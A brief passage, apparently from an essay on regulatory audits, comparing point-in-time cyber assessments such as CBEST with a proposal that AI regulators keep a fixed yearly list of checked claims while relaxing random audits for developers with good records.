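Professional readers can make the same mistake as the hospital. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to use them in addition to their own continuous testing. A manager who has just finished a nine-month exercise may prefer to think the work is done.

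Busy regulators are similarly tempted to look less closely at a developer with a clean self-assessment. MRO substitutes self-certification for an audit only where the risk is lower. An AI regulator could follow that rule by shortening the random part of the audit for developers with good records, but never the list of claims that the auditor checks every year. That list would also need to change. By the following January, it should include a question about which products still run the old filter.
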